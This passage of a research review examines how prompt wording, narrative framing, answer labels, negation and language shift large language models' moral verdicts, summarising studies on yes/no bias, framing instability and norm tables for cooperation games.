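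*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that when experimenters tell models playing a game what to maximise, the outcomes follow largely from the payoffs. Such experiments show that models can sustain norms, but not what the models themselves treat as at stake. Similarly, GPT-5's verdicts under the moral information prompt are poor evidence of what it approves of by default. Wei and colleagues use only the basic prompt to look for built-in preferences, although even that prompt steers the models slightly by telling them to consider status.

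*CoopEval* (2026) tests derivation more directly. It has models propose mechanisms, such as contracts, for games in which individual and common interests conflict. It then calculates how often each model's proposals would make cooperation a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. A similar test for norms would state the group game's payoffs and error rates, have the model fill in all twelve entries of the table, and check the five that the theory fixes.

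Testing a model on the skills it needs to derive a norm can also show where the derivation fails. *Cooperate or Collapse* gave models separate problems on how the shared resource changes and how much each agent can safely take. Accuracy on these problems explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in how long the models' groups survived, depending on the problem type. A model that can't work out when free riding benefits an agent is unlikely to derive "one bad, halt", however clearly the prompt states the goal.

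### Following instructions or unstable judgement

A magistrate who is told to prioritise deterrence may pass harsher sentences without being inconsistent, because knowing the purpose of a judgement gives a judge a reason to judge differently. On this view, a model whose verdicts change when the prompt states a goal has understood the instruction, and a model that ignored the goal would be a less competent judge.

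Some of the results fit this view well. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Phi-4 approved of helping a good recipient every time under all four instructions, and approved of refusing to help one in less than 8 per cent of versions. Their verdicts changed mainly for bad recipients, where the named norms disagree. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed their verdicts most when both co-players were bad, which is where the added advice most clearly applies.

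Earlier work also suggests that the ability to follow such instructions varies between models. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, told GPT-3.5 to play economic games as a cooperative, competitive, altruistic or selfish character. Its choices matched the descriptions to some extent, particularly in a one-off dictator game. They also describe an experiment by Horton in which instructions to care about fairness, total payoff or self-interest had the expected effects on newer versions of GPT-3 but no effect on older ones.

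Other results look more like instability. Llama approved less of cooperative behaviour when asked to reward it. Gemini's approval of refusing a good recipient rose from 0.025 to 0.073 when the goal was to maximise cooperation, although no norm in the leading eight allows such refusals. Gemini also became stricter about helping bad recipients with the universalisation sentence and more lenient with the motivation sentence, although both prompt the model to consider how its opinions affect cooperation.

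Pires and colleagues tested each instruction in a single wording. They averaged over thousands of stories, so a few names or topics are unlikely to have caused the larger changes, but a paraphrase of the instruction might have had a different effect. If "we want people to help each other as often as possible" moved Gemini in a different direction from "our goal is to maximize cooperation", it would be hard to conclude that the model was pursuing the goal.

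The size of a change can't settle the question either. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about government actions that restrict people's rights. The models answered without a role, as a staunch defender of individual rights, and as a staunch defender of government authority. Their answers differed substantially between the two roles, and Samway and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of how easily a prompt can steer a model. But a model that is good at playing roles would also show a wide gap. It would be more worrying if an irrelevant sentence had a similar effect, or if a role moved the answers in the wrong direction.

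An opposite goal, such as discouraging cooperation, would therefore be a useful test of the models that judged donors, although a weak response would be ambiguous. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found that average scores for values such as benevolence stayed close to the models' defaults even under prompts to strongly reject those values. A model might recognize an antisocial goal but not follow it, and a recognition question like the one Dierking and colleagues used could help to identify such cases.

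On the present evidence, the answer differs between models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's response to signalling looks like instruction-following, because the model became stricter towards every kind of refusal and no stricter towards help. Llama 3.1 8B's responses to signalling and universalisation look unstable, because they contradict the instruction or no longer follow any recognisable cooperative norm. Qwen 2.5 7B hardly distinguished between the instructions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro seem to have applied the advice they received, but didn't infer the less obvious rule that the goal required.

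## How the situation is described

When a model's verdict changes with the wording of a situation, the change is evidence of bias only if the new wording adds no relevant information. Suppose Marta refuses to give Jonas money for lunch. A prompt could use different names, include how hungry Jonas is, tell the story in Marta's voice, or begin with the weather. These changes leave her action the same, but some could affect whether it was right. A careful judge has reason to be harder on Marta if Jonas hasn't eaten for two days, but not because of the weather.

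### Names and topics

The averages in the norm tables of Pires and colleagues do not show either kind of change. Across all 21 models together, changing the gender or region suggested by the characters' names moved the average entries by up to almost 10 per cent. The models were more likely to approve when a woman refused to help a man, and less likely when a man refused to help a woman. When both names suggested the same gender, approval stayed close to the overall average. Names affected verdicts on refusing help more than verdicts on giving it.

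A name is no reason to judge someone differently. A model that assumed a woman feels unsafe when a man asks her for money would be applying a stereotype, because nothing in the prompts suggests this. The size of the bias is less certain. Averaging over 21 models cancels out biases that point in opposite directions, so individual models may be more biased than the average. Each region also has only four names, so an odd reaction to one of them could look like a reaction to the region.

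Topics had a larger effect. Approval of refusing a bad recipient was almost 40 per cent lower when the prompt described a concrete request and stated the costs and benefits than when it did neither. Pires and colleagues don't say whether they mean percentage points, but their plots show differences between averages, which suggests that they do.

Much of this looks like a response to real information. Refusing someone who needs money to eat is plausibly worse than refusing an unspecified favour. A vague request also doesn't specify whether the benefit exceeds the cost, as the donation game requires, so a model's leniency may reflect possible costs that the prompt doesn't mention. The norm table is more of a problem, because it has a single entry for refusing a bad recipient, whatever is at stake.

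### Retelling real dilemmas

The largest test of retelling uses real stories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or asked for more information. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote each post in eleven ways:

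- Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
- Two viewpoint edits retold the story about "the main person", or kept the first person but replaced the forum's slang with a question such as "Am I at fault?"
- Six persuasive edits added a remark, for example that the narrator's friends disapproved or that the narrator had done nothing wrong.

The four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict across three runs on the original post.

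| Model | Original posts on which three runs disagreed | Flips after surface edits | Flips after viewpoint edits | Flips after persuasive edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All models | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

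Surface edits probably did change some verdicts, at least in the models other than DeepSeek, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that they changed no more than the models' own inconsistency would. The first column overstates that inconsistency for this comparison because it counts a post if any of three runs disagrees, whereas a flip depends on a single run. If a post has two plausible verdicts, one further run will differ from the majority of three only a third to two-thirds as often as the three runs will disagree with one another. For GPT-4.1, that means 1.3 to 2.6 per cent, well below the 7.3 per cent of verdicts that changed after surface edits.

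The viewpoint edits had a much larger effect, but viewpoint may not be the main cause. For the original posts, the prompt asked whether the narrator was "the asshole" and offered the forum's abbreviations as answers. For the rewritten posts, it offered labels such as "At_Fault", and someone can be at fault without being an asshole. The first-person edit hardly changed the viewpoint, since the posts were already in the first person, yet it flipped 21.3 per cent of verdicts, compared with 27.3 per cent for the third-person edit. Most of the effect could therefore come from removing the forum's language and changing the labels.

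The rewriting may also have altered some facts. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. But one reviewer noted unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, and their rate of agreement implies that they overlapped on only one post.

Some of the persuasive edits could reasonably affect a judge's verdict. Adding remarks that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, which could be sensible if those people knew more about the conflict. Having narrators defend their actions backfired, raising that share by 1.9 points. In one post, a man says he questioned his girlfriend's choice of tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and asks whether he was wrong. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his question, three models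 blamed him. The edit also removed his doubts, and a person might be kinder to a narrator who expresses doubt.

### The same story with different instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions while keeping the stories fixed, using a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts. The standard instructions asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative asked for the explanation first, and another moved the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task. A third gave the model the post without any instructions.

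The structured versions agreed with one another 67.6 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Only 35.7 per cent of cases matched across "all three protocols", but it isn't clear which three these are. In an appendix, 59 to 68 per cent of each standard model's verdicts matched across the three structured versions, so the 35.7 per cent figure seems to include the free answers.

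When the models answered freely, they blamed the narrator in 9.2 per cent of cases and gave no verdict in 21 per cent. Under the standard instructions, they blamed the narrator in 38.2 per cent. GPT-4.1 mini sorted the free answers into the five categories, but it agreed with one human rater only 48 per cent of the time and with another 56 per cent, so some of the apparent disagreement must be sorting error. It was much more reliable at judging only whether an answer blamed the narrator, so the fall in blame is probably real.

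Moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5 per cent of verdicts on 100 unedited posts, although it added no information about the conflict. It changed 11 per cent of Claude's verdicts and 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's, even though GPT-4.1 had been the most consistent model when given the same prompt repeatedly.

According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, instructions affect verdicts more than any change to the story. The sample exaggerates the difference because it contains equal numbers of posts for which GPT-4.1 had blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone and no one. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and those verdicts are the most stable. Extended reasoning barely improved agreement across the three structured versions, which rose from 67.8 to 69.2 per cent for Claude and was 61.3 per cent for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1,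 compared with 58.6 per cent for V3.

### "Should" and "should not"

A question about an action can also be phrased negatively. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, including one about a repairman who could rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's disability. The models had to agree or disagree with the statement that he should rob the store, or with the statement that he should not. Agreeing with the first statement or disagreeing with the second counted as endorsing the robbery.

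Across all 14 dilemmas, the four small open-weight models endorsed the action 24 per cent of the time when the statement was positive and 77 per cent when it was negative. With the same change in wording, endorsement rose from 25 to 34 per cent in the eight US commercial models and fell from 37 to 21 per cent in the four Chinese ones. The models agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time about positive statements and 59 per cent about negative ones.

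The small models' answers look less strange before they are converted into endorsements. The models agreed with about 24 per cent of the positive statements and 23 per cent of the negative ones, so they mostly disagreed with both kinds.

Disagreeing with both statements isn't always a contradiction, because an action can be permissible without being required. Under simple standing, Marta may refuse to help Jonas but doesn't have to. A judge who follows that norm should disagree both that she should refuse and that she should not. A researcher who scored these answers as Elkins and Chun did would wrongly record a change of mind.

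However, permissibility can't explain much of their own result. Human coders read 198 of the responses and found only one that described the action as permissible but not required. They also judged that 39 of 102 apparent endorsements were not genuine, mostly because the model's reasoning opposed the action. The instability is real, but smaller than the jump from 24 to 77 per cent suggests.

Negation matters for norm tables because Pires and colleagues described every refusal as a decision to "not help". A model that overlooked the word "not" would approve of refusing about as often as of helping. Llama 2 7B came close to this, but the other models clearly distinguished helping from refusing.

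### Relevant and irrelevant context

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested changes to a story that are supposed to affect moral judgment. They started from 302 of the ambiguous dilemmas written by Scherrer and colleagues, each offering a choice between keeping and breaking a moral rule. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that "hostages" might become "your family". Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

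A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts about as large as the models'. Close relationships moved people most (12.2 points), followed by suffering (10.5) and benefits (8.3), whereas most models responded most strongly to benefits. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift on the same dilemmas as people did. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation between a model's shifts and people's must reach about 0.44 to be clearly different from zero, and many of the reported correlations are lower.

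The survey shows that shifts like these are ordinary, but not that they are justified, since people may favour their families more than they should. Sauter and Schirmer also did not test irrelevant changes for comparison, so adding text of any kind could have caused some of the shift.

An experiment with deliberately irrelevant material suggests that this possibility is serious. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 short narratives and pictures with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant mood, such as a description of a foul smell. They placed the narratives before dilemmas from the same collection and joined the two with the word "Later". In ambiguous dilemmas, adding a narrative changed the probability that a model chose a given action by 10 to 21 points on average.

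In dilemmas with an obvious answer, adding an unpleasant narrative lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the right action by 30 points. But unpleasant narratives lowered this probability by at most 9 points in any model when compared with neutral ones. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from adding a story, not from the story's mood.

Mood mattered more when models judged other people's behaviour. With an unpleasant narrative in the system prompt, Gemma 3 4B's probability of answering "wrong" rose by 48 points compared with no narrative, and by 53 compared with a neutral one. Shaw and colleagues found consistently smaller effects in GPT-4.1, the only large model in their main tests. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce the effect, and it made some of them more sensitive to the narrative.

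*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline, comparing reframed stories with plain paraphrases. The study reframed stories about moral, medical, legal and interpersonal decisions in three ways. Reframing flipped the choices of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in 28.6 per cent of cases on average, but paraphrasing alone flipped about 18 per cent.

| Change | Flips, range across three models | Flips after plain paraphrase |
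|---|---|---|
| Narration that stresses certain values | 36.3–47.2% | 18.0–21.5% |
| Emphasis on short-term or long-term consequences | 23.0–37.9% | 15.9–23.3% |
| More vivid wording | 8.6–17.4% | 11.3–18.5% |

Vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase. Value-laden narration had a much larger effect, but Hwang and colleagues always made it favour the option the model had first rejected, which is the best way to make the model change its answer. The narration may also have changed the facts. In their example, one version calls a social media post unsafe for people and another calls it a contested idea that opens a debate, so moderators who read different versions would learn different things about the post.

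### The language of the prompt

Translating a story should not change its facts, but speakers of the new language may hold different norms. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open-weight models in six languages. Speakers of each language had supplied the reference judgements for one set of dilemmas, so a model that adopted the local norms of each language could have scored well in all six.

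The models' average weighted F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On a separate set of dilemmas judged by Chinese annotators, the models did no better in Chinese than in English, and scored highest in Russian.

Their explanations differed less between languages. Farid and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning of Qwen3.5 27B, the most accurate of the 13. Its reasoning relied mainly on consequences in five languages, and more on duties only in Hindi. Changing the language therefore doesn't seem to have made the models apply the norms of its speakers. A low score in Hindi may only reflect poorer comprehension of Hindi, and comprehension questions about the same stories would help to distinguish this from a difference in norms.

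### Why ambiguous cases move most

Verdicts change most easily when a model had no firm preference to begin with. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this by asking each model about 200 of the original posts 15 times and calculating the normalised entropy of its answers:

NE = −(1 / log 5) × Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict *k*, one of five possible verdicts. Fifteen identical answers give an entropy of 0, and a split of 12 to 3 gives about 0.31. The predicted chance that a rewrite would flip the verdict was 15 to 25 per cent at an entropy of 0.05 and 35 to 55 per cent at 0.4, depending on the model.

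Verdicts that blamed no one or everyone were also the least stable. Reported flip rates were 54.0 per cent when a model had first blamed no one, 50.6 when it had blamed everyone, 29.8 when it had blamed the narrator and 8.9 when it had blamed the other party. These figures are doubtful because they imply an overall rate of at least 18 per cent, but the reported rate for all content edits is 12.4 per cent. Their order is more believable because it fits the entropy result.

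Changes in wording shift approval more in ambiguous cases partly because of how log-odds convert to probabilities. Suppose a change in wording lowers the log-odds of approval, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by the same small amount δ in every case. The probability of approval, *p*, then falls by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ, which is largest when *p* is 0.5 and close to zero when *p* is near 0 or 1. Large shifts in ambiguous cases therefore don't show that a model reasons worse about them.

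The rule has exceptions, such as Llama 3.2 3B, which reacted more strongly to distractors in clear dilemmas than in ambiguous ones. Sauter and Schirmer also found that models with a strong average preference for keeping moral rules shifted about as much as other models.

In a norm table, the entries for good recipients are mostly close to 0 or 1, while many of those for bad recipients lie in between. Phi-4 approved of refusing a good recipient in 2.9 per cent of versions and a bad one in 52.9 per cent. If telling the story differently lowered the log-odds of approval by 0.5 in both cases, approval would fall to 1.8 per cent for the good recipient and 40.5 per cent for the bad one. Phi-4's nearest norm would then change from simple standing to image scoring, even though the log-odds had fallen equally in both cases.

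## How the answer is requested

The way a prompt asks for an answer can also change a close verdict, even when the story stays the same. Suppose a prompt ends with "Do you approve of Marta's refusal? Answer yes or no", and the model answers "no". The model may disapprove of the refusal, or it may tend to answer "no" to any question or to pick whichever option comes last. The answer can't distinguish between these explanations, because the disapproving answer in this prompt is both the word "no" and the last option.

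### A preference for "no" and a preference for a label

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set a moral rule against a greater overall benefit. In the dilemmas about moral rules, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

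A habit of answering "no" could produce the same result, because "no" means doing nothing when the question is whether to act. In a second study with 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues found that the models again favoured inaction, and that all of them except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", a tendency people did not show. Rephrasing the question could therefore change these models' decisions even when the physical action was the same.

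Labels such as "Case 1" and "Case 2" can cause similar problems. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an experiment by Takemoto in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model chooses who dies. In one scenario, Case 1 kills three elderly people crossing on a red signal, and Case 2 kills two adults and a boy inside the car. With 50,000 scenarios and the original labels, Llama 2 7B gave almost the same results as in Takemoto's study. About 80 per cent of its answers were usable, and it chose Case 1 in 53 per cent of those.

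Oh and Demberg then replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)", which often reversed the model's decisions. Swapping the two original labels also noticeably changed the measured preferences.

Oh and Demberg also found that Takemoto's program had distributed the characters' attributes unevenly between the labels. If Case 1 spared the younger group in 70 per cent of scenarios, for example, a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to favour the young. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models no longer had significant preferences on several dimensions. The same models were accurate in scenarios without a dilemma, however the prompt was varied, so the labels seem to matter mainly when the reasons on each side conflict.

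### Separating the stance from the pull

Huang (2026) measured these influences separately in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. The study used 20 published dilemmas, nearly all with the same text as in Cheung and colleagues' materials. In each dilemma, one option causes harm or breaks a rule for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. The main results exclude two dilemmas about a vet because some models refused to answer them. The study tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families at different reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials.

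The basic tool is a flip pair, which consists of two questions that pose the same decision but reverse one feature of the answer. For Marta's refusal, the questions could be "Do you approve of it?" and "Do you oppose it?" Let *p*(+) be the probability that the model supports the refusal when "yes" supports it, and *p*(−) the probability that it supports the refusal when "no" does. Then

*z* = *p*(+) + *p*(−) − 1

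*b* = *p*(+) − *p*(−)

Here *z* is the model's stance, from −1 (always against the refusal) to 1 (always for it), and *b* is how strongly the answer form pulls the model towards "yes" (positive) or "no" (negative).

Suppose the model answers "yes" to the approval question 30 per cent of the time and "no" to the opposition question 80 per cent of the time. Then *z* = 0.30 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.10 and *b* = 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50. The model is almost neutral about the refusal but strongly inclined to say "no". A researcher would record 30 per cent support by asking only the first question and 80 per cent by asking only the second.

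This calculation assumes that approving and opposing are exact opposites. Someone who is neutral could honestly say "no" to both, and *b* would wrongly count that as a pull. Huang has some evidence against neutrality as the explanation, because the models nearly always chose a side when they could answer in their own words.

The pull can still come from the word or from its position. Huang therefore asked each question with "yes or no" and with "no or yes". If *d*₁ is the value of *b* when "yes" comes first and *d*₂ its value when "no" comes first, then

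pull of the word = (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2

pull of the position = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2

The two pulls add up to *d*₁, which Huang calls the apparent bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an apparent bias of −0.91, so it must have answered "no" at least 91 per cent of the time on average, both when asked if it approved and when asked if it opposed. The pull of the word was −0.70 and the pull of the position was −0.21. These values imply that *d*₂ was about −0.48, so printing "no" first would have roughly halved the bias.

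### Verdict attachment

A model that answers "yes" may favour the word itself or the act of affirming, and balancing the order of the options doesn't show which. To separate the two, Huang gave the answers neutral labels, as in "'A' for yes or 'B' for no". Huang varied three things independently: whether the question used "approve" or "oppose", whether A meant yes or no, and which option came first. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of each question.

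Across the eight versions, each letter and each position stands for the affirmative answer half the time, so preferences for a letter or a position cancel out. The model's stance on the action also cancels out, because affirming supports the action in half of the questions and condemns it in the other half. If a model still affirms more often than it denies, Huang calls the difference "verdict attachment."

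| Pull | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent yes/no bias | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Word ("yes" positive, "no" negative) | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Position (first positive, last negative) | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Letter (A positive, B negative) | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| Verdict attachment, with A and B as labels | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5's bias is almost entirely towards particular words and positions. When the answers were letters, it did not clearly favour either verdict, though it did favour the letter B. Its figures are less reliable than Luna's because the scoring program couldn't read many of its answers, and the figures for letter answers cover only 11 of the 18 dilemmas.

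Luna looks nearly unbiased in the yes/no test, but its answers with letters are inconsistent. Its verdict attachment and stance together show that it affirmed approval in about 57 per cent of trials and opposition in about 85 per cent. If the model treated approving and opposing as opposites, the two figures would add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to about 142.

Huang concludes that a yes/no test can miss a large verdict attachment even when the questions and the order are balanced. However, Luna's plain yes/no answers may not contain this attachment. "Yes" is also the affirmative verdict in these answers, so an attachment should appear in the pull of the word, which was only −0.03. Either a pull of about 0.45 towards the word "no" offsets the attachment, or the attachment arises mainly when a prompt assigns labels to the answers.

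Another of Huang's tests makes the second explanation more likely. When the labels were the Chinese words for "yes" and "no", Luna's verdict attachment was +0.36, but its bias towards one word over the other was only +0.02.

The attachment also depends on how the question is reversed. Huang repeated the test with two fully rewritten questions, one about each course of action, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". With A and B as labels, Luna's attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13. Across three sets of labels, it was between +0.07 and +0.13, which was no longer clearly different from zero. Its apparent yes/no bias grew from −0.08 to −0.35. The +0.42 result is therefore specific to one kind of question.

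### Close cases and settled ones

An average pull also depends on which dilemmas the researcher chose, because the form of the answer, like the wording of a story, changes close verdicts more than settled ones. Huang modelled the chance of supporting an action as

*p*(±) = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*)

Here θ is the model's stance according to separate ratings, *m* is its susceptibility to the answer form, and *s* is how gradually its answers change from one side to the other. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

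In a balanced dilemma (θ = 0), a model with *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.2 supports the action 73 per cent of the time in one form and 27 per cent in the other, so *b* is 0.46. If θ is 0.8, the rates are 99 and 95 per cent and *b* is only 0.04, although the model is equally susceptible in both dilemmas.

A small average bias can therefore mean either that a model has little bias or that too few dilemmas were close calls to reveal it. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had almost no yes/no bias, even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. Gemini 3 Flash also had little bias, but only three dilemmas were close calls for it, and Huang's fitted curve suggests that more close calls would have revealed a bias towards "no".

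In a norm table, the form of the answer should matter most for bad recipients, where the models' verdicts are least settled.

### What reasoning changes

Asking a model to reason before answering reduced the largest biases. The table compares each model's results without reasoning and with the most reasoning Huang requested from it.

| Model | Pull | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
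| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apparent bias | −0.91 | −0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Apparent bias | −0.74 | −0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Apparent bias | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Position | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Word | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Verdict attachment | +0.42 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Apparent bias | +0.01 | +0.11 |

In Sonnet 4.6, reasoning nearly removed the effect of position but left the effect of the word unchanged. Reasoning also halved Luna's verdict attachment, but the apparent bias stayed close to −0.08, so a researcher who measured only the apparent bias would have missed the improvement. GPT-5.4 mini favoured "yes" only when it reasoned.

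Models don't always reason when asked to. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5 per cent of trials. With an allowance of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven tokens. A study that reports only the requested setting could conclude that reasoning has no effect, even though the model hardly reasoned.

### Ratings, balanced questions and free text

Huang tested three ways to measure a model's stance without the bias of a yes/no answer. One was to ask for ratings. The model rated an action and its alternative separately, on scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The wording of the questions varied between "acceptable", "right" and "should", and half of the scales ran in the opposite direction. The stance is the average rating of the action minus that of the alternative, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

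Estimates typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions of the rating question, depending on the model, which is much less than the largest yes/no biases. The direction of the scale affected the estimates much more than whether it ended at 10 or 100.

Reversing a scale isn't enough on its own, because averaging the results can make a fixed habit look like neutrality, as with paired choices. In an earlier study, *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 older models how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, with statements about sacrifice and the greater good. They reversed the scale in half of the prompts and averaged the results, so a model that always wrote "7" would average 4. They therefore checked how much the answers varied, and discarded 5 of their 30 measurements as too inconsistent. They chose the cut-off by eye, so another researcher might have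 kept or dropped a few more.

The second remedy is to ask both questions of a flip pair, in both orders, and use only the stance *z*. This requires no new kind of answer and can also measure the pull, but each question needs a good opposite.

The third remedy is to let the model answer in its own words. Huang prompted the model to state what it would do without using yes, no or a letter. Two judge models from different companies then classified each answer as choosing one course, choosing the other or making no clear commitment. Their classifications matched for 99.3 per cent of the answers they both scored, including all 22,471 in which both found a clear choice.

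The stances taken from free text closely matched the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across 21 configurations, and they matched the balanced yes/no answers equally well. This makes it more likely that all three methods measure the same judgement. But a correlation compares only how the dilemmas rank, so it wouldn't show whether one method made a model more permissive about all of them by the same amount.

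The judges agreed with each other, which shows they could read the answers reliably, but the request still shaped what the models wrote. One of Huang's prompts began "You must decide", which may partly explain why about 97.5 per cent of answers contained a clear choice. The prompt was also about what the model itself would do, so the answers are closer to a strategy than to a norm for judging others. To measure a norm with free text, a researcher would have to ask what the model thinks of someone else's action.

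A judge model could also have recovered some of the answers that Pires and colleagues' scoring program discarded, and recorded refusals to judge as a separate outcome.

### Few dilemmas and changing models

The 1.35 million trials give very precise estimates of how each model answers these 18 dilemmas, but they don't make the dilemmas representative of moral questions in general. The dilemmas are also well known, so the models may have seen them in training.

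Huang ran one small check on ten new dilemmas, using Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. The earlier results predicted an average pull of −0.44 for the word and −0.37 for the position, and the observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor. For the position, reusing the old averages worked slightly better, so the check is stronger evidence that Haiku's average pull is stable than that the fitted curve is accurate.

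Companies can also change how a hosted model behaves without changing its name. Between June and August 2026, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's sensitivity to order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while a measure of its yes/no bias stayed at −0.273. The order comparison uses only 11 matched groups of prompts, but it is still a reason to record the date of every answer and to repeat some old prompts before combining data from different months.

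### What "yes" affirms

Adding "not" to a question can make the answer "yes" ambiguous. Someone who answers "yes" to "Do you not agree with what Finn did?" may mean that they agree or that they don't. Languages differ in which reading is usual. Japanese *hai*, normally translated as "yes", typically confirms the negative statement.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested eight models in six languages, with 1.1 million replies about up to 105 short moral stories. In one part of the study, the models had to begin a sentence with "yes" or "no". The researchers scored each of these replies twice, first by applying a fixed rule to the opening word and then by having another model interpret the whole sentence.

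After ordinary questions, the two readings of the same replies gave nearly identical patterns of judgement (median correlation 0.99). After negative questions, the correlation was only 0.67, and the readings contradicted each other in 31 per cent of replies. The sentences still closely matched what the models wrote when they could begin however they liked (0.94). The models therefore mostly kept their judgements but changed what "yes" referred to.

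The meaning of "yes" in answer to a negative question varied even within a language. After English questions beginning "Don't you think", the models almost always used "yes" to affirm the statement with the "not" removed. After "Do you not agree" or "Do you not oppose", they did so only 22 per cent of the time, so no single scoring rule would work for both kinds of question, let alone for all six languages.

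With ordinary questions, the study also found a pull towards "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language, so the pull isn't limited to English or to the models in Huang's earlier tests. The average was −0.11, which corresponds to a *b* of −0.22 because Huang and colleagues define the pull as half the difference between the two forms. When letters stood for complete statements, the models slightly favoured the second statement, and also whichever statement repeated the word used in the question.

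The models took sides less often in free text, perhaps because the prompt asked only for one sentence and didn't require a decision. About 85 per cent of these sentences gave a clear verdict. The rest took both sides, attached conditions or took no position, which a forced yes or no would have hidden.

### "Is this action acceptable?"

Wei and colleagues' question suits a flip pair, because an action that isn't acceptable is unacceptable. A researcher could ask "Is this action acceptable?" in half of the prompts and "Is this action unacceptable?" in the rest. The opposite should be a single word, since "Isn't this action acceptable?" would bring back the ambiguity of negative questions. The researcher could also swap the meanings of 1 and 0, since the answer to the original question is always one of the two.

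The balanced entry in the norm table is the average of *p*(+) and *p*(−). With the probabilities from the earlier example, 0.30 and 0.80, the entry for Marta's refusal is 0.55. The first question alone would have given 0.30. If the other three entries fit both norms, the model would count as following image scoring on the first question alone and simple standing after balancing.

A pull towards affirming can't by itself explain why GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to image scoring, because it would make them approve of withholding more often, and they usually disapproved. A pull towards denying, or towards the answer 0, is a more plausible explanation. It would lower approval of withholding and might leave approval of contributing almost unchanged, because the models favoured contributing so firmly. Huang didn't test either model. GPT-5.5 showed little verdict attachment in Huang's tests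 (+0.10 without reasoning and about zero with it), but it could still have a preference between 0 and 1.

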